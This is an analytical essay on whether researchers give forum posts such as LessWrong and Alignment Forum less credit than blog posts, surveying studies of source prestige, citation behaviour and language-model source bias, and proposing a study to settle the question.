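The respondents judged reliability mainly by who had produced the material. Fifteen mentioned renowned authors, 14 renowned institutions and seven renowned companies. Eight mentioned citations or endorsements, which could include votes on Stack Overflow. None described a way to assess the content itself. These answers fit the authorship explanation better than a rule against forums. Respondents who trust votes might even prefer a popular forum post to a blog with no ratings.

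The sample is small and comes from one country and a neighbouring field. The questions were open-ended, so respondents who didn't mention code or evidence may still value them. A Stack Overflow answer is also usually easier to test than an argument about future AI, which limits what the survey can show about alignment forums.

Researchers gave different answers when they rated a list of possible signs of quality. Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), in *Credibility of preprints*, surveyed 3,759 researchers across many disciplines, who rated open data and independent verification as more important than information about the author. But 35% still rated the author's institution as very or extremely important, and another 28% as moderately important, according to *How Does Author Affiliation Affect Preprint Citation Count?* (2022). People may also underestimate how much a famous name affects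 them.

A well-known blog can owe its standing more to its author than to careful argument. Williams, Shardlow and Rainer (2021), in *Towards a corpus for credibility assessment in software practitioner blog articles*, had annotators label almost 20,000 sentences from "Joel on Software", a widely respected blog by Stack Overflow co-founder Joel Spolsky. The annotators found 9,202 claims but only 1,586 sentences of reasoning. One piece of reasoning can support several claims, so these counts don't show that most claims lacked support. Williams and colleagues also cite earlier work in which two of them argue that the medium alone can't determine the quality of grey literature.

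### A respected host

The London School of Economics (LSE) runs several blogs whose editors select and revise contributions. *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?* (Arrebola, 2017) found more than 800 journal articles and books in the Scopus database that cited these blogs. Over 80% of the citing works were in the social sciences. Arrebola then interviewed some of the authors who had cited the blogs several times.

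Most interviewees didn't consider a blog post a substitute for a journal article. Richard Watermeyer, who studies the effects of research outside universities, said that blog posts could be good evidence in the right context, and ranked the LSE blogs above some other outlets because the LSE blogs' contributors were well regarded. This suggests that a host can raise a post's standing, but the interviews can't show whether the LSE's famous name, its editing or its established authors matter most. They also left out anyone who had read an LSE post and decided not to cite it, and Arrebola worked for the LSE on the project.

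Some interviewees cited LSE posts even when a journal article was available. Tim Oliver, an LSE academic, wrote posts as "glorified footnotes" with more detail than the published study, and cited them for that detail. The geographer Niall Cunningham cited a post because a large project was taking too long to be formally published. In both cases, the posts offered something the formal version couldn't at the time, which is also a good reason to cite a forum post.

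Distill's editors were less optimistic about how much a venue's status can help, but they were discussing institutional credit, while Arrebola's interviewees were choosing sources for their own papers. Neither case closely matches the Alignment Forum, which restricts who can post but, unlike the LSE, doesn't edit posts.

### Missing citations and missing forums

Peer reviewers often tell authors which earlier work they should have cited. If reviewers recommended blogs but almost never forum posts on the same subjects, that would be evidence of a discount. *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers 76,143 reviews of 21,598 NeurIPS and ICLR submissions. Reviewers recommended at least one missing paper for about 35% of the submissions. Most of the recommended papers were from leading conferences, and more than 60% had come out within three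 years of the submission.

However, this result can't show whether reviewers ignore forums. Long and colleagues wanted to train software to recommend scientific papers, so they removed links to anything else and looked up the remaining references in academic databases. If a reviewer had recommended a LessWrong post, their method would probably have discarded it. The NeurIPS reviews also covered only accepted papers. Counting the links to forums, blogs and company pages in the original reviews would be a fairly easy way to start measuring a discount.

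A systematic review can miss forum posts in a similar way. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, and included 383 papers. They left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they described as "central platforms" for discussing AI safety in certain communities, and listed the omission as a limitation.

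Their search also left out arXiv, which they acknowledged is often where AI safety research first appears, so the main criterion was peer review. They made one exception for preprints, adding some high-impact arXiv papers that they found by following references from 11 influential papers. Forum posts had no similar route into the review. That could reflect a lower opinion of forums, but it could equally result from following references between papers, which works poorly for sources that papers rarely cite.

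### Experiments that change only the label

Experiments that ask people to judge the same work under different labels avoid most of these problems. No published experiment seems to have compared a forum label with a blog label, but several have varied other information about a source.

Bornmann, Ganser and Tekles (2023), in *Anchoring effects in the assessment of papers*, asked researchers to rate a paper that they had recently cited, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some respondents saw how highly the paper ranked for citations, some saw its journal's rank, and some had to enter an arbitrary code. A control group saw no number. The table gives the average ratings:

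| Number shown | Below the median | At or above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code | 75.3 | 76.0 |
| Journal's rank | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Paper's own citation rank | 75.3 | 79.0 |

Only the difference for the paper's own rank was statistically significant here, although a regression also found a small effect of the journal's rank. The response rate was about 1.8%, and the papers mostly came from highly ranked journals. The respondents had already decided that the paper was worth citing. The experiment suggests that a journal's rank has little influence on people who know a paper, but it didn't test anything as unlike a journal as a forum.

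Citation counts could matter more for forum posts. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports an earlier experiment in which showing researchers the citation counts of papers they had cited lowered their ratings of the less-cited half. A forum post shown with zero citations might look worse for the same reason. Poor indexing could then make a post less trusted as well as harder to find, and readers might wrongly attribute the lower trust to the forum.

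Students seem to rely on similar clues. In *Starstruck by journal prestige and citation counts?*, Eika and Sandnes (2022) asked 148 students how much they trusted publications, showing them only the kind of details found in a reference. A high citation count and a recent date had the most influence, while author names and the type of publication mattered less. The types were journal and conference papers, which students may find harder to tell apart than a machine learning researcher would find LessWrong and ICLR.

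An author might also leave out a forum post to keep it from making the whole reference list look weaker. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Knetsch, in *Lower-rated publications do lower academics’ judgments of publication lists*, found that economists thought less of a list of publications when it included lower-rated ones. Reviewers may care much less, however, about one weak item in a paper's reference list.

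Typeface can affect people's judgement. James and Kjorstad (2025), in *Factors that influence perception of research quality*, designed an experiment in which roughly 5,000 economists would see a cover page made in either LaTeX or Microsoft Word, with or without spelling and grammar errors. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, summarises their result as a preference for LaTeX. Converting a forum post into an arXiv paper changes its appearance as well as its venue, so a better reception wouldn't necessarily be due to arXiv's name.

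Experiments with AI readers are relevant if researchers use language models to find sources or check drafts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting facts about an invented person, building or event, and asked which was right. They measured the effect of naming the sources as

*P*(A, sources named) − *P*(A, no sources named)

where *P*(A) is the probability the model gives to the first answer. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individual people and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse the preference.

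A personal blog is roughly comparable to a named person in this experiment, and a pseudonymous forum post to a social media user. The overall ranking didn't separate named people from social media users, but the comparison is loose because neither is a scholarly source.

Popov tested newer models by changing only a document's filename, which included a person's name, an AI model's name or no author. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four texts 10,944 times. Changing the filename typically changed the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, but the effect depended heavily on the text. Compared with "Sergey", the name "Chen" raised Gemini's score for one text by 0.24 points and lowered it for another by 0.35, and the average difference across all four texts was close to zero. An experiment on venues that used only a few posts could hide opposite effects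 in the same way, since a discount on conceptual posts could cancel out a preference for forum posts about methods.

Other experiments with AI readers also vary the author more than the venue. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), several models agreed with a statement most when no source was given, and slightly less when it was attributed to a person or another model. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a test that paired identical texts with random author names and institutions, and mentions an audit in which AI reviewers of machine learning papers favoured highly ranked institutions. These results support the authorship explanation, at least for AI readers.

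### Whether caution is justified

Readers have good reasons to be careful with forum posts. LessWrong doesn't require review before publication, authors can change their posts later, and many posts make claims about future systems that nobody can test yet. Comments don't always make up for the lack of required review. One participant in a discussion about reviewing alignment posts expected forum reviews to be poor on details, because typical commenters don't know enough machine learning to judge those.

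Readers who can't check a claim can reasonably consider how often similar claims from the same place have been right. This caution should mostly disappear once they have code to run or a proof to follow. It should also apply to a personal blog with no more checks than the forum. A forum deserves less trust than a blog only if comparable posts there are wrong more often, and nobody has measured that.

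Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment research needs stricter standards than most machine learning. A model can do very well on average and still fail catastrophically in rare cases, so claims that it is safe need stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater. This argument applies to alignment claims wherever they appear, including in conference papers.

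The same paper provides some evidence that formal papers often lack independent checks. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations or remaining risks in some detail. With no positive cases among *n* papers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

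*z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96

which gives 27.8% for ten papers. The practice could therefore still be fairly common. Navaie also classified the papers alone, and a larger study with a second person to check the classifications is under way. The pilot didn't compare reviewed papers with unreviewed ones, so it can't show that peer review makes no difference. It does suggest that readers shouldn't assume that somebody has independently tested the main claim of an alignment paper.

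Peer review may also be getting less reliable. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica (2026) reports that the journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and now receives that many in 19. She thinks there are too few human reviewers to handle this growth without a drop in quality, and argues that noisier reviewing encourages people to submit sloppy papers and hope to get lucky.

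Peer review catches some errors even though it is noisy, so it can still justify some extra trust. But most arXiv papers haven't been reviewed when they first appear, so a lack of review can't justify dismissing forum posts while accepting arXiv papers. arXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't check whether the results are right. *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), on preprints in computing, also lists doubts about their credibility among their drawbacks. Caution is therefore a reason to treat a forum post much like a blog post or a new preprint by the same author.

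### A study that could decide the matter

A convincing study would combine real citations with an experiment. Researchers could begin by matching forum posts with personal blog posts on the same subject, from the same year and by authors with similar publication records. The posts in each pair should both be about methods or both be conceptual, and should be equally easy to find on Google Scholar. Annotators who couldn't see the venue could then label the reasoning and evidence in each post. When Williams and colleagues labelled the same features in Spolsky's blog, their annotators agreed well, with a score of 0.82 where 1 is perfect agreement.

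The researchers would then look for papers that use each post, whether or not they cite it, by searching for distinctive terms, formulas and code. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the citation rate from 50% to 40%, they would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)/0.1² ≈ 385

uses of posts from each venue. They would need more in practice, because several papers that use the same post aren't independent of one another. Conceptual posts would be the hardest part, since two people can easily have the same idea without either having read the other.

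To test whether forum posts lose a larger share of citations to their arXiv versions than blog posts and company articles do, researchers could compare examples of each whose arXiv versions have nearly the same text. They would count how often papers written after both versions were available cite the original. If 30% of these citations went to the original blog posts but only 10% to the original forum posts, the existence of an arXiv version wouldn't be enough to explain the difference.

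In the experiment, machine learning researchers would read short passages from a paper, each with a reference supporting its main claim. The reference's title, author and year would stay the same, but its venue would be chosen at random from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, a personal blog, a company website, arXiv and ICLR. Participants would say how much they believed the claim and whether, as reviewers, they would accept the reference. A second group would read the source itself, labeled with one of the same venues. This part could follow a trial from 2000, described in *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, in which 264 physicians rated medical articles and abstracts with or without the journal's name.

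All versions should use the same formatting and hide citation counts, since both can affect ratings. The experiment should vary whether the author is well known, and use dozens of passages so that a few unusual ones don't skew the result. Paying conference reviewers to take part might avoid a low response rate like that of Bornmann and colleagues. Repeating the test with AI readers would be cheap, as Popov's first 10,944 scores cost about $36, but it couldn't replace human participants.

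The explanations predict different results:

| Main explanation | Citations of matched posts | Randomly assigned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Poor indexing | No gap among equally findable posts | No effect of venue |
| Subject matter | No gap within methods posts or within conceptual posts | No effect of venue |
| Authorship | No gap among authors with similar records | An effect of the author's name, not the venue |
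| arXiv versions | No gap after adding citations of both versions | No effect of venue |
| Distrust of people in the community | The same authors' blogs and papers also do badly | An effect of names that readers link to the community |
| Discount on forums | A gap remains | Lower ratings for the forum labels than for the blog label |

More than one explanation could be right, and the two parts of the study could give different results. Researchers might rate a claim as less trustworthy when the reference names LessWrong, yet cite forum posts as often as blogs because they need the techniques. If the labels had no effect but matched forum posts still had fewer citations, the most likely reason would be a difference that the matching had missed.
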